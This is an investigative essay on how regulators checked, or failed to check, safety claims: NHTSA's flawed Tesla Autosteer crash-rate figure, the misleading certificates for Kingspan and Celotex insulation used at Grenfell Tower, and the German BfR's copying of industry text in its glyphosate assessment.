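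When NHTSA (2016) first wrote to Tesla, it asked for each car's total mileage and the miles driven with Autosteer on. It did not ask for airbag deployments or the mileage when Autosteer was installed. It evidently asked for the installation mileage later, and Tesla gave the last reading before Autosteer was installed and the first reading after.

Suppose a car's last mileage reading without Autosteer was 2,000, its first reading with Autosteer was 10,000, and its latest was 20,000. NHTSA counted 2,000 miles as driven before Autosteer and 10,000 as driven after, and ignored the 8,000 in between. If Autosteer was installed at 9,000 miles, the agency counted less than a quarter of the miles driven without it. If the airbag also went off at 6,000 miles, the agency still counted that crash, so the car's "before" crash rate would be four and a half times too high.

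The firm sorted the cars by the readings Tesla had supplied:

| Readings supplied | Cars | Deployments before | Miles counted before | Deployments after | Miles counted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both, and identical | 5,714 | 32 | 42.0m | 64 | 52.8m |
| Both, but different | 8,881 | 36 | 22.7m | 45 | 63.2m |
| Only the first with Autosteer | 14,260 | 15 | 0 | 46 | 78.4m |
| Neither | 14,791 | 3 | 0 | 32 | 41.5m |
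| Other gaps in the record | 135 | 0 | 0.1m | 5 | −0.1m |
| Total | 43,781 | 86 | 64.8m | 192 | 235.9m |

NHTSA apparently assumed that the 14,791 cars with neither reading had Autosteer when Tesla sold them, so it counted all their miles as "after". This was probably right for most of them, but the agency counted airbag deployments in three of the cars as "before", so the assumption can't have held for all of them.

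The 14,260 cars with only the later reading are a bigger problem. They must have driven some distance without Autosteer, since 15 of their airbag deployments count as "before", but NHTSA counted no miles for that period. Altogether, 18 of the 86 "before" crashes have no matching miles. Leaving them out lowers the "before" rate to 1.05 per million miles, and the fall in the crash rate after Autosteer shrinks from 39 per cent to about 22.

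Among the 8,881 cars with two different readings, the uncounted miles came to roughly 59 million, or 2.6 times the counted "before" miles. The result for this group depends almost entirely on how many of those miles were driven before the cars received Autosteer. If every car received it at the start of its gap, the group's crash rate fell by about 77 per cent. If every car received it halfway through, the rate fell by about 30 per cent, and if every car received it at the end, the rate rose by about 61 per cent. The firm also found that most of the uncounted miles belonged to cars with very few counted "before" miles, which suggests that the agency had undercounted the "before" period much more than the "after" period.

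The last 135 cars hardly affect the result, although eleven of them were counted as having driven negative miles because the agency treated a missing odometer reading as zero and subtracted another reading from it. NHTSA also wrote that about a third of the cars had been driven before Autosteer was installed. By the firm's count, two thirds had, and the agency included "before" miles for only half of those.

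### The cars with complete records

For 5,714 cars, 13 per cent of the total, the two readings matched, so the mileage at installation was known. Their crash rate rose by 59 per cent, from 0.76 deployments per million miles before Autosteer to 1.21 after. When Quality Control Systems used a regression model to adjust for mileage, the odds of a deployment were 2.4 times as high with Autosteer installed.

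This does not prove that Autosteer was dangerous, and the firm did not claim that it did. There were only 32 crashes before and 64 after, and on those counts alone the true increase could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 to 140 per cent. Nobody outside Tesla knows why these cars had matching readings and the others did not, so they may not be typical.

The way cars were selected also biased the data against Autosteer. NHTSA had asked only about cars with Autopilot, and a car scrapped before the software arrived could never receive it. The worst crashes from before Autosteer are therefore probably missing, while cars wrecked afterwards are still counted. Of the 86 cars that crashed before Autosteer, 83 were later driven with it, as one would expect if the data left out write-offs.

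The regression also gave the odd result that cars became less likely to crash the further they drove. This may be because a car in a repair shop after a crash covers no miles, or because the data are wrong. R.A. Whitfield, who runs the firm, said of the data, "We don't know if it's true or not," according to the Los Angeles Times' *An agency hid Tesla crash data for nearly two years* (2019).

Even complete mileage data would not have shown whether Autosteer itself reduced crashes. Niedermeyer (2019), in *NHTSA's Flawed Autopilot Safety Study Unmasked*, pointed out that Tesla's cars also had automatic emergency braking and collision warnings, which insurers' researchers had found to cut frontal collisions by 40 per cent. Tesla had switched these on before Autosteer, but some of the "before" miles were driven even earlier, without them, so a real fall in crashes could have come from these features.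 Alain Kornhauser, who ran Princeton University's autonomous vehicle engineering programme, objected that the agency had compared cars with and without Autosteer when it should have compared driving with it on and off. NHTSA had asked Tesla for each car's Autosteer miles in its first letter, but its published comparison did not use them. It could also have compared the cars with Teslas of the same model and year whose owners had never bought Autopilot, but it did not request data on those.

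In August 2018 the Highway Loss Data Institute, which analyses insurers' claims, reported that Model S cars with Autopilot enabled had 13 per cent fewer collision claims. It found no statistically significant change in claims for injuries or for damage to other people's property. The institute did not depend on Tesla for its data. Its findings are compatible with a small benefit but give little support to a 40 per cent one.

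### 641 days

Whitfield doubted the claim from the start because it was so large. On 24 February 2017 he requested the data under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone ask for federal records. NHTSA promised a response by mid-April but did not send one, and on 28 June he sued its parent department. Safety Research & Strategies' *Quality Control Systems Corp. Sues DOT for Tesla Data* (2017) noted that Tesla's four responses in the public investigation file were almost entirely redacted.

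In July the agency formally refused, arguing that publication would probably cause Tesla "substantial competitive harm" and that the records were part of its internal deliberations. Tesla backed the first argument with a declaration from one of its engineering directors on how rivals could extract its secrets. In September 2018 Judge Dabney Friedrich declined to rule for either side, but she found both arguments weak. Safety Research & Strategies' *New Analysis Challenges Bold Tesla Claims* quotes her view that the agency's investigator had done "a straightforward mathematical calculation". NHTSA then withdrew its promise of confidentiality to Tesla and released the spreadsheet on 27 November 2018, 641 days after the request. The case added to what Wolfe (2019), in *Dubious record for highway safety agency in public information lawsuits*, described as the agency's poor record in defending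 such suits.

Tesla quoted the safety claim in public while arguing that the evidence for it should stay private. Trade secrecy, which normally protects a design or a process, protected that evidence. A company can have good reasons to hide some of its data, but neither Tesla nor the agency had to choose between keeping the records secret and withdrawing the figure.

Whitfield's check meets the standard for independent verification set out earlier, although he had only the numbers that Tesla had sent and could not test whether they were true. Tesla neither chose nor paid him, and he received no outside money for the lawsuit or the analysis. He was not disinterested, since his firm had criticised NHTSA before, but the spreadsheet is public and anyone can repeat his calculations.

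### What Tesla and the agency made of the figure

On 23 March 2018 Walter Huang died in California when his Tesla Model X, on Autopilot, drove into a highway barrier. Tesla responded publicly that the US government had found the first version of Autopilot "to reduce crash rates" by up to 40 per cent. NHTSA had written only that the rate dropped after installation, but Tesla credited the government with finding that Autopilot caused the drop.

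In May the agency publicly contradicted the company. It said it had made a "cursory comparison" that did not consider whether Autosteer was on and "did not assess the effectiveness of this technology", Insurance Journal reported. The agency had wanted to see whether cars with Autosteer crashed more often, which would have justified a deeper investigation. That was a sensible check for a defects office, but undercounting the "before" miles was a serious mistake because it could hide the increase the agency was looking for.

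When the re-analysis appeared in February 2019, NHTSA replied that it was reviewing the report "with interest" and would comment as appropriate. No fuller answer seems to have followed. Niedermeyer wondered whether agency staff had colluded with Tesla, but offered no evidence. Smith, the law professor who had written about General Motors' model bill, gave Claims Journal a more convincing explanation. He said an overworked agency had done a "back of the envelope calculation" that took on more significance than anyone had intended.

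Tesla complained that Whitfield had dismissed the data from all but 5,714 cars. He replied that he had not dismissed any data, because the essential data were missing. The company also cited newer figures, which it had calculated itself, of one crash per 2.9 million miles with Autopilot in late 2018 and one per 1.6 million without it. This comparison does separate driving with Autopilot on from driving with it off. But Tesla's manual told owners to use Autosteer only on highways and similar roads, so the figure without Autopilot covers most of the city driving, where cars crash more often per mile.

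### The second Autopilot investigation

The National Transportation Safety Board also investigated Brown's death. Its chairman said in 2017 that "system safeguards were lacking" and that Tesla had let the driver use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for. NHTSA had noted in its own report that the system did not prevent use on any type of road, but accepted that Tesla had considered how drivers might misuse Autopilot and had dealt with the unreasonable risk.

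By 2024 NHTSA had reached a different conclusion. In an investigation covering about two million cars, its staff examined 956 crashes reported up to August 2023. They set aside 489, because the information was too thin, another driver was at fault, Autopilot was off or the crash was unrelated. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2024) divides the other 467 into three patterns:

- In 211, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to respond to.
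- In 111, the car left the road after the driver had switched Autosteer off by accident.
- In 145, the car left the road where the surface was slippery.

The agency counted at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a part. It blamed a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do. In December 2023, Tesla had recalled every car with Autopilot, conceding that the controls might not be enough to prevent misuse, and offered better driver warnings as the remedy. When the agency closed the investigation in April 2024, it opened another into whether that remedy worked.

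These findings don't show whether the 40 per cent figure was right. The agency studied how crashes happened and did not calculate a crash rate, so Autopilot may prevent more crashes than it contributes to. But the earlier finding of "almost 40 percent" fewer crashes had made further questions look unnecessary, and the useful evidence came from reading individual crash reports.

Many of those reports existed because of the Standing General Order, the 2021 rule that also supplies the crash counts behind Waymo's statistics. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the agency, told MPR News (2025) that she had seen "crash after crash after crash, predominantly Teslas". Tesla's executives objected that the rule made the company look worse than it was, and they had a point about the raw counts. Tesla's cars send data to the company, and NHTSA warns on the web page where it publishes the reports, *Standing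 General Order on Crash Reporting*, that a maker with good data links to its cars may report more crashes than one that relies on customers to call.

### Crash data in 2025 and 2026

The rule survived but was loosened in June 2025. Makers of driver-assistance systems such as Autopilot must now report a crash if the system was on within 30 seconds of it and the crash killed someone, sent someone to hospital, set off an airbag, or involved a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. Consumer Reports, a nonprofit that tests products, pointed out that they no longer have to report a crash just because the car had to be towed.

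The reports are still useful. Electrek, a news site about electric vehicles, described a fatal crash after which the police wrote only that the driver had lost control. Tesla's report to NHTSA confirmed that the car's driver-assistance system was on.

The agency still collects neither mileage nor fleet sizes, so the federal data cannot confirm the crash rates that Tesla and Waymo advertise. In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a notice about extending the reporting order, NHTSA calls the order an "early-warning mechanism" for defects and says it did not design the order to compare companies. The agency rejected a request to stop collecting driver-assistance reports, because they had informed numerous investigations, and it plans to make the order a permanent regulation.

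Companies can also ask NHTSA to withhold three fields from the public: the software version, whether the car was on a type of road the system was designed for, and the written account of the crash. The Washington Post sued for such details about Tesla. Tesla argued in response that competitors could use them to analyse how effective each version of its software was, according to Engadget's *Tesla is trying to stop certain self-driving crash data becoming public*. Anyone checking a safety claim would want to do the same analysis.

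Courts have since been more receptive to this argument than Judge Friedrich was in 2018. In September 2025 she let NHTSA withhold other Tesla records because the company kept them private and the agency had promised to do the same, according to the Justice Department's *Greenspan v. DOT* (2025). The declaration in that case linked each kind of record to a specific harm. The Supreme Court had also ruled in 2019 that companies no longer have to prove substantial competitive harm for their information to count as confidential. In the Washington Post's case, a judge ruled that Tesla's software versions and crash accounts could stay secret, but that NHTSA had not shown any harm from releasing the data on road types (Mealey's, *Partial Judgment Granted To Tesla In FOIA Dispute Over Vehicle Safety Records* (2026)).

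Tesla's claims have grown. Its finance chief reportedly called a car using Full Self-Driving, the successor to Autopilot, "10x safer" than one driven by a person, and Musk showed a chart claiming 85 per cent fewer crashes. The system still needs an attentive driver. In June 2026 Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal listed the problems with these figures in a letter to NHTSA (Senator Markey's office, 2026), based largely on a Reuters investigation. For its own cars, Tesla had counted only crashes that set off an airbag, but for other cars it had counted all crashes that ended with a tow, which are more common. It had compared its fairly new cars with the average American car, which is much older. It had also counted a crash against the software only if the system was on within five seconds of the impact, while the federal rule uses 30 seconds.

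All three choices favour Tesla, and none involves a false number. Someone reading the federal crash files would probably not notice them. The senators asked whether NHTSA had ever independently evaluated the claims, and requested an answer by 6 July. To evaluate them, NHTSA would need Tesla's mileage data, which it demanded and obtained during an investigation in 2016 and could demand again.

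## Building-control certificates for combustible insulation in Britain

The British bodies that approved plastic foam insulation for tall buildings relied mostly on manufacturers' wording and on each other's certificates, whereas NHTSA did its own calculations on Tesla's data. Celotex's RS5000, which made up most of the insulation on Grenfell Tower, got its certificate in 2014, but the mistakes behind it go back to certificates issued in 2008 and 2009 for a rival board, Kingspan's K15.

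### What "limited combustibility" meant

England's Building Regulations require a building's outer walls to adequately resist the spread of fire. For buildings over 18 metres high, or about six storeys, the government's guidance on meeting this requirement, Approved Document B, recommended insulation of "limited combustibility", which it defined by laboratory tests. Mineral wool passes these tests, but K15 and RS5000 could not have, because they were combustible plastic foams.

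The guidance also offered another route, a fire test called BS 8414. A manufacturer could build a complete wall, with its cladding, insulation and fire barriers, and light a fire at the bottom. If the wall stayed within published limits, known as BR 135, builders could use it above 18 metres. A pass covered only that exact wall, because changing the cladding can completely change the result, so a foam board could not pass by itself.

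Manufacturers also advertised a rating called Class 0, which concerns how a product's surface reacts to fire. A foam board can have a Class 0 surface and still burn. Many people in the construction industry believed that a Class 0 board was acceptable on tall buildings, and Kingspan and Celotex both exploited the mistake. To support its Class 0 claim for K15, Kingspan tested only the product's foil covering, fixed to a backing that could not burn.

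Most architects and building inspectors could not judge these tests, so they looked for certificates. The British Board of Agrément (BBA), a commercial body, issued the ones the industry trusted most. LABC ran its own scheme on behalf of the councils. One council assessed a product, a panel from several councils checked the assessment, and all the other councils were supposed to accept the certificate without further checks. NHBC, which sells warranties on new homes, competed with councils as a private building inspector. It had to decide whether to accept the two boards on the sites it inspected, though it did not certify them.

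### How Kingspan shaped its Agrément certificate

In 2008 Kingspan had one successful BS 8414 test, from May 2005. The test wall was clad in a type of cement-based board that nobody would install on a real building, which Kingspan had chosen to represent any cladding that does not burn. Ivor Meredith, who arranged the test, told the Grenfell Tower Inquiry that staff at BRE, the testing laboratory, had suggested a pass could support a report covering other such claddings. BRE later refused to write one. A BRE manager denied knowing of any such discussion, but the inquiry believed Meredith.

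By September 2006 Kingspan had changed K15's ingredients and its foil, and the new foam performed much worse in fires. In December 2007 a wall containing it failed the test, and Meredith warned his managers that the foam had burned "on its own steam". Three more walls failed in 2008. Kingspan kept using the 2005 result to sell the new foam.

The BBA issued its first certificate for K15 in October 2008, after months of exchanging drafts with Kingspan. Its June draft limited K15 to buildings with no storey above 18 metres, which Meredith called a potential "disaster". The BBA removed the limit at Kingspan's request. The published certificate instead referred readers to the certificate holder, Kingspan, for advice on taller buildings. Kingspan's staff almost always answered that K15 was suitable and referred customers to the certificate.

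Kingspan also supplied the fire claims. On 3 October Gareth Mills, one of its technical advisers, proposed a sentence stating that K15 met the BR 135 limits. The BBA printed it word for word, although the limits apply only to whole walls. The Class 0 claim came from a Kingspan brochure, and the BBA never had any evidence for it. The BBA also wrote on the front page that the boards "will not contribute to the development stages of a fire". No witness from either organisation could explain what this meant or what it was based on. The BBA removed the statement in 2015.

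Kingspan had not told the BBA that the foam had changed or that four walls had failed, though its contract required it to report changes and new information. The BBA might have learned something by assessing K15 at the factory first, but it apparently skipped that step because other Kingspan products already had BBA certificates.

In December 2008 the BBA proposed amending the certificate to make clear that Kingspan had tested only one specific wall. Philip Heath, Kingspan's technical manager, told colleagues, "Let the file gather dust, guys." The amended certificate seems to have come out only in July 2013.

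### The Herefordshire assessment

A month after getting its BBA certificate, Kingspan asked LABC for one too. Herefordshire had no buildings over 18 metres, but its council took on the assessment because Kingspan's factory was nearby. The council gave the job to David Jones, a building-control surveyor who also handled the department's marketing. Jones had never assessed a product for LABC and had no training in fire tests.

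Jones could see that the work was beyond him and rang LABC. He recalled being told that K15 already had a BBA certificate, that the BBA would have examined the tests, and that he did not need to investigate further. LABC disputed this, but none of its witnesses could say who had spoken to him, and the inquiry had no doubt that he was right. LABC's own manual advised assessors that a certificate from an accredited body would probably make further checks unnecessary.

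On 5 December 2008 Jones met Heath and a colleague, Andrew Pack, at Kingspan's offices. They gave him the BBA certificate and a sales brochure, and he asked for nothing else. He copied the list of fire tests from the certificate into his summary without reading any of the test reports. He wrote that, based on those results, K15 "can be considered as a material of limited combustibility", and concluded that builders could use it on parts of a building more than 18 metres above the ground.

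The BBA's certificate misrepresented the fire test and the surface rating, but it did not describe K15 as a material of limited combustibility. Jones, who wrote the sentence that did, told the inquiry that he had taken the phrase to mean hard to set alight, and that his meeting with Kingspan had left him with the impression that K15 fitted the description. He conceded that he would not have written the sentence if he had looked at the tables in the government's guidance. Reading the 2005 test report would have helped him less, because he did not know that a result applied only to the wall tested, and the report could not have shown that Kingspan had since changed the foam.

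Jones was counting on Kingspan to correct any mistakes in his draft, because publishing false information could damage its reputation. Heath and Pack both knew that K15 was not a material of limited combustibility, but Heath called the draft "GOLD" and Pack asked Jones to issue it.

The other safeguard was LABC's panel, which looked at the assessment in March 2009. The panel asked only why LABC was approving K15 as a system when it was plainly a product. This question mattered more than the panel seems to have realised, because the fire evidence applied to a system and Kingspan wanted to sell a product. Nobody answered it, and LABC issued the certificate in May.

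Heath announced the certificate to colleagues, putting "material of limited combustibility" in bold. When one of them asked which test results had persuaded LABC, he replied that Kingspan had sent Jones so much fire data that it had "probably blocked his server", although Kingspan had sent none. Four days after the announcement, Heath ordered an end to fire tests on K15. Kingspan's technical staff had been trying to make a version that could pass, but the certificate removed the commercial reason to continue. In June he wrote that the company would rely on the certificate "until we are challenged". By August Meredith was reporting that questions about K15 on tall buildings had stopped.

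### A competitor's complaint

Larry Cody, a director of Rockwool, which makes mineral wool insulation, wrote to LABC in September 2009 and again in October, objecting to the words "limited combustibility" and pointing out that lives could be at risk. Barry Turner, LABC's director of technical policy, replied only in February 2010, after a third letter. He wrote that he did not think he should discuss the matter with a competitor, and he defended the certificate without checking its contents.

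Turner had regarded the complaint as a rival's gripe. Rockwool did stand to gain if builders stopped using K15, but Turner could have checked Cody's claim without trusting Rockwool, just by comparing one sentence of the certificate with the definition in the government's guidance. LABC later conceded that Cody's concerns were reasonable and that Turner's response was inexcusable.

Staff at BRE were also worried about "misuse of data" in the certificate, but none of them seems to have raised it with Kingspan. Wintech, a façade consultancy, had been asking Kingspan awkward questions since 2006. In an email to a friend about one of these exchanges, Heath wrote, "imagine a fire running up this tower". He told the inquiry that he had been making light of a frustrating situation.

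The certificate lapsed in 2012. LABC issued another in August 2013, again on Herefordshire's assessment. The new certificate cited LABC's own 2009 summary, the BBA's 2008 certificate and a newer Kingspan brochure as evidence. The panel reviewed a draft in June and again missed the false claim about combustibility. Mills of Kingspan then sent LABC two drawings and a description of K15's uses, which LABC added without showing them to the panel. One drawing showed K15 on a steel frame and the other behind terracotta cladding, and nobody had successfully tested either wall.

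LABC's manual for this scheme told assessors that a BBA certificate gave "absolute assurance" and that they should not question the product further. A council that followed the manual would repeat the BBA's mistakes, and in this case LABC had also made some of its own.

### How Celotex followed

Celotex could not understand how a rival was selling combustible foam for tall buildings. It estimated that it had missed sales of 70,000 square metres of insulation between August 2012 and January 2013 because it had no such product. It gave the problem to Jonathan Roper, a business graduate who had joined straight from university in 2012 and had no scientific qualifications.

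On 1 November 2013 Roper wrote to his manager, Paul Evans, that the market did not understand the rules. He thought only the building-control officer was likely to challenge a product, and that Kingspan had dealt with that risk through the wording of its BBA and LABC certificates. He added that Celotex's insulation board should not realistically go behind most cladding panels, because "in the event of a fire it will burn". Celotex could have sold the board only for walls that had passed a test, though Roper thought this would require "a complete re-education of the market", or given up on selling it for tall buildings. On 4 November its managers decided to test a wall and then apply to LABC.

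In January 2014 Roper asked LABC how K15 had obtained its certificate. According to Inside Housing, David Ewing, LABC's technical sales director, replied that because the board was Class 0 "it can be termed a material of limited combustibility". This was a new justification for the 2009 mistake, which Roper did not correct. It would have applied equally to Celotex's board, which was also rated Class 0.

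Celotex's first wall failed in February, and its second passed in May with the help of the hidden fire-resisting boards. Roper listed the boards in his slides for a management meeting that month. He also wrote that nobody understood the test and that building inspectors' knowledge varied widely. Roper told the inquiry that Evans later asked him for a version of the slides "for general business use" that left out the boards and the failed test. Evans did not remember asking for it. He denied that Celotex had meant to take advantage of confusion in the market, but the inquiry did not believe him.

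The inquiry also concluded that Philip Clark, who ran the test for BRE, knew about the extra boards and deliberately left them out of his report. Clark denied this. Celotex asked BRE to remove the one photograph that showed them, but BRE left it in. Celotex then gave customers a shortened report with no photographs. Harley, the cladding contractor at Grenfell Tower, received a copy on 27 August 2014.

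LABC's certificate for RS5000 dates from the same month. LABC took the wording, including a typing error, from Roper's email. It also consulted the manufacturer on the text, as it had with K15. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's evidence list includes a version of the certificate "sent to Celotex for comment".

Even an honest test would not have justified this certificate, because BRE's classification covered only one wall design, with thick cement-based panels on a steel frame, and LABC treated it as approval of the insulation board itself. Celotex's deception made the evidence worse, but LABC had already made the same basic mistake with K15, whose manufacturer, Kingspan, had described a real test pass as if it applied to the product.

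| Certificate | What it was based on | Main claim |
|---|---|---|
| BBA for K15, 2008 | Kingspan's wording and a 2005 test of an older foam | K15 met the fire limits for tall buildings |
| LABC for K15, 2009 | The 2008 BBA certificate, a Kingspan brochure and a meeting | K15 could count as a material of limited combustibility |
| LABC for K15, 2013 | LABC's 2009 summary, the 2008 BBA certificate and a newer brochure | Builders could use K15 above 18 metres with suitable non-combustible materials |
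| LABC for RS5000, 2014 | BRE's report on the rigged test and Celotex's email | Builders could use RS5000 on tall buildings |

The first three certificates all described K15 as suitable for tall buildings, but they all depended on Kingspan and on one fire test of a foam that it no longer made. An inspector who compared them might reasonably have mistaken their agreement for independent confirmation.

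### NHBC asks for the tests

NHBC began asking Kingspan difficult questions in late 2013. Meredith repeatedly promised to send evidence that did not exist. By February 2014 NHBC was asking Kingspan to approve each steel-framed project in writing, which still left the manufacturer to judge its own product. On 16 June NHBC said it would reconsider accepting K15 on tall buildings unless Kingspan produced test evidence within two weeks. Kingspan produced none in that time, and NHBC did not carry out its threat. That November NHBC staff described LABC's claim about limited combustibility as "all garbage" and the approval of K15 on tall buildings as "an accident waiting to happen".

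NHBC was firmer with RS5000, which it refused to accept on tall buildings. On 19 June 2014 two NHBC staff, David White and Graham Perrior, met Celotex to discuss the test. They suspected that Celotex had over-engineered the wall by using large panels 12 millimetres thick with hardly any gaps between them. After they left, Celotex's staff wrote possible answers on a whiteboard. One was that only 12-millimetre panels had been available, although Celotex had deliberately chosen them over thinner ones.

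NHBC refused RS5000 without discovering the hidden boards. Its staff looked at the visible parts of the wall and asked whether anyone would build one like it, which was enough to show that the test was a poor guide to real buildings. NHBC probably also found it easier to refuse a new product, and lose one manufacturer's goodwill, than to refuse K15, which was already on many of the buildings it had approved. Refusing K15 would have raised questions about people's homes.

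LABC had much the same information that summer. On 11 July NHBC passed on a "friendly warning" about K15 from an official at the government department responsible for building regulations. Five days later a façade consultant emailed to ask how LABC could approve K15 on an untested steel frame, and Ewing never replied. On 6 August LABC's Doug Basen told Ewing he feared that many buildings might have K15 in walls that no test covered.

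Ewing answered that Kingspan had told him it had done the testing, though it had not yet sent the results. He was also preparing a quote to certify up to 30 other Kingspan products and was keen to win the work. LABC extended K15's certificate through the autumn. It did not warn councils that evidence was missing or ask whether they had already approved tall buildings based on its certificates.

NHBC's refusal had no effect on sites where it was not the inspector. Kensington and Chelsea council, a member of LABC, was responsible for building control at Grenfell Tower.

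### What burned at Grenfell Tower

The inquiry found that the fire spread so fast mainly because of the cladding panels, which were thin sheets of aluminium with a polyethylene core. The foam boards behind them contributed to how fast and how far it spread. Most of the boards were RS5000, and about 5 per cent of the insulation was K15. Kingspan did not learn until after the fire that the contractors had used K15.

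K15's more important connection with the tower was through its effect on Celotex. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry concluded that Kingspan's dishonest marketing had created a false market for foam on tall buildings and led Celotex to enter it, but held Celotex responsible for its own dishonesty. It also found that "serious incompetence" at the BBA and LABC had helped Kingspan, though neither body intended this.

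The panels had a BBA certificate too. Their French maker, Arconic, obtained it in January 2008 and sent Harley a copy in April 2014 to support using the panels on the tower. Fabricators could rivet the panels flat or fold them into boxes called cassettes, the form used at Grenfell. Test reports from 2014 and 2015 put the cassettes in Class E, close to the bottom of the European scale, but Arconic did not pass the reports to the BBA when it received them. Even in 2018 Arconic refused to give the BBA test information about panels with polyethylene cores, saying the certificate no longer covered them. The BBA learned of an earlier cassette test only from an expert's report to the inquiry. It suspended the certificate for non-disclosure in November 2018 and withdrew it in March 2019.

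The BBA had asked Kingspan too few questions about K15, whereas Arconic withheld results that the BBA needed. As early as 2006, Colin Southgate, who sold Arconic's panels in Britain, told senior colleagues that the company had given customers certificates that did not cover the products it was selling them.

### Replies, reforms and prosecutions

Kingspan acknowledges "wholly unacceptable historical failings" in part of its British insulation business, but points out that the inquiry did not find that they caused the fire. It reads the final report as showing that the type of insulation was immaterial, because the panels were unsafe with any insulation. The company accepts that it should have repeated the 2005 test after changing the foam, and that it should have disclosed that the walls it tested in March and July 2014 contained experimental versions of K15. The July wall passed, and Kingspan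 used the result to sell the standard board until 2020.

Kingspan describes parts of the early BBA and LABC certificates as "capable of being misunderstood". That understates the problem with the 2009 certificate, which would have led a builder who read it correctly to conclude that he could put K15 on a tower block. The company maintains that K15 is safe in walls that have passed a full test. It has received enquiries about some 170 projects that may contain the board, and knows of only a few that needed remedial work. A law firm that Kingspan commissioned to review the business found in January 2024 that the company had carried out all the firm's recommendations.

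At the hearings, Celotex's witnesses disagreed with one another. Roper admitted that the company had concealed the boards and given BRE a false reason for removing the photograph. Evans at first insisted that he had not known about the boards until 2017, then accepted that he had learned of them by May 2014.

In 2018 the government banned combustible materials from the outer walls of new residential buildings over 18 metres in England, so test results no longer determine whether combustible insulation can be used there. The Building Safety Act 2022 created a regulator that handles building control for new high-rise homes, so their developers can no longer choose who inspects them. Neither measure would have required Kingspan to disclose its failed tests to a certifier. In 2024 the Grenfell Tower Inquiry recommended that manufacturers should have to provide a product's full testing history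 to get a certificate.

On 30 September 2026 the Metropolitan Police asked prosecutors to consider charges including corporate manslaughter and gross negligence manslaughter over the Grenfell fire (Reuters, *UK police ask prosecutors to consider manslaughter charges over Grenfell fire*, 2026). The files cover 54 people and 20 companies and organisations, including the housing ministry and Kensington and Chelsea council (Designing Buildings, *Grenfell investigation files passed to CPS*, 2026). The possible offences also include fraud and misconduct in public office, and prosecutors have promised decisions before the tenth anniversary of the fire on 14 June 2027 (Hits Radio, *Grenfell fire investigators pass files on 20 firms and 54 people to prosecutors*).

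Lawyers expect the Grenfell cases to be difficult because there are many possible defendants and complex chains of responsibility, according to Law360's *Grenfell Prosecutors Face Difficult Path From Inquiry To Trial*. Prosecutors also cannot use witnesses' evidence to the inquiry against them, because the Attorney General promised this to get them to testify. Much of what the public knows about how Kingspan and Celotex obtained their certificates comes from Meredith and Roper, who gave evidence on those terms.

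## The German glyphosate assessment and its copied passages

The council surveyor who approved K15 for tall buildings had no training in fire tests and relied on the manufacturer's claims. By contrast, Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR) employs toxicologists, and it had the manufacturers' original studies when it assessed the health risks of glyphosate, the weedkiller in Roundup, for the European Union (EU). Yet it copied whole pages of its assessment word for word from the companies' application, along with most of the explanation of how it had reviewed the published research. The BfR replies that its experts checked the text they adopted. They may well have done so, and other regulators have since reached the same conclusion about cancer, but readers of the assessment could not tell whether the copied text had been checked.

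### How the EU renews a pesticide

The EU approves a pesticide's active ingredient for a limited period. To renew the approval, companies submit a dossier containing the safety tests they have paid for, a summary of each test and a review of the published research. One member state, the rapporteur, writes an assessment report on the dossier. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) puts that report out for public comment, reviews it with experts from the member states and publishes its own conclusion. The European Commission and the member states then decide whether to renew the approval.

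Monsanto filed the glyphosate dossier in May 2012 for the Glyphosate Task Force, the group of companies that applied. Germany was the rapporteur. The BfR wrote the chapters on health, and the German Environment Agency reviewed the published research on environmental harm. In 2015 more than 70 experts from public bodies across Europe reviewed the German report, according to EFSA (2017).

That March the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, classified glyphosate as "probably carcinogenic to humans", while the BfR declared that it was not carcinogenic. In May The Guardian suggested that the companies had written much of the BfR's text. Germany's agriculture ministry denied this and told parliament that the relevant chapters contained only assessments by BfR staff.

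### What the software found

Weber and Burtscher-Schaden (2019) tested that denial in *Detailed Expert Report on Plagiarism and superordinated Copy Paste*, which nine members of the European Parliament from three political groups commissioned. They used WCopyfind, a text-matching program, to compare the German report with the companies' dossier. They then read the matches and decided which to call plagiarism under the BfR's own definition, "unauthorised use under the pretence of authorship". A copied abstract with its source cited therefore did not count.

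| Part of the assessment | Author | Text copied | Text classed as plagiarism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers' own health studies | BfR | 81.4% | 0% |
| Published health studies | BfR | 72.8% | 50.1% |
| Published environmental studies | German Environment Agency | 2.5% | 0.1% |

The chapters on the manufacturers' studies contain the most copied text but no plagiarism, because the BfR told readers that it was reproducing the companies' descriptions and would add its own comments in italics. It did not tell readers this in the chapters on published studies.

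Those chapters include 58 ratings on the Klimisch scale, which toxicologists use to grade a study from "reliable without restriction" to "not reliable". The BfR took all 58 ratings, with their remarks, from the companies' dossier. It therefore repeated the companies' grade of "not reliable" for every study that reported a higher risk of non-Hodgkin lymphoma, a blood cancer.

The BfR also left out some of the names credited in the text it copied. The dossier credited its review of research on DNA damage to Larry Kier, a former Monsanto employee who was by then consulting for the company. The BfR reproduced about 94 per cent of the chapter without mentioning him. In the cancer chapter, it put a comment that the dossier attributed to two Monsanto reviewers under the heading "Additional comments", without their names.

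The BfR even copied the account of its method. Its introduction explained "the approach taken by RMS", meaning the rapporteur member state, but the passage on published research was mostly Monsanto's description of its own review. The dossier stated that many of its ratings of papers were followed by comments. The BfR changed this to "RMS comments", although all 30 comments came from the dossier and the BfR had removed or altered the attribution in 22 of them. Weber and Burtscher-Schaden concluded that the BfR had deliberately deceived its readers. A drafter may instead have changed the sentence expecting colleagues to add comments later. Either way, someone edited the sentence, so careless pasting does not fully explain it.

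Both investigators were already involved in the dispute over glyphosate. Stefan Weber, a plagiarism researcher, had accused the BfR of misconduct in 2017 after examining three of its subchapters for the environmental group Global 2000. Helmut Burtscher-Schaden, a biochemist, worked for that group and had written a book against glyphosate's approval. But they published their raw data, two outside plagiarism specialists checked samples, and the BfR does not deny the copying. Their count of copied text is therefore reliable, though the 50.1 per cent figure also depends on their judgement of what a reader would have understood.

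### The BfR's defence

The fullest defence is the BfR's *Glyphosate assessment*, a press release from September 2017. European law requires applicants to summarise the studies, including published ones, and doesn't require authorities to run their own experiments. The BfR says its experts read the original studies, deleted many passages that were false or scientifically invalid, and replaced them with their own. Where a company had described a study correctly, they saw no reason to rewrite it.

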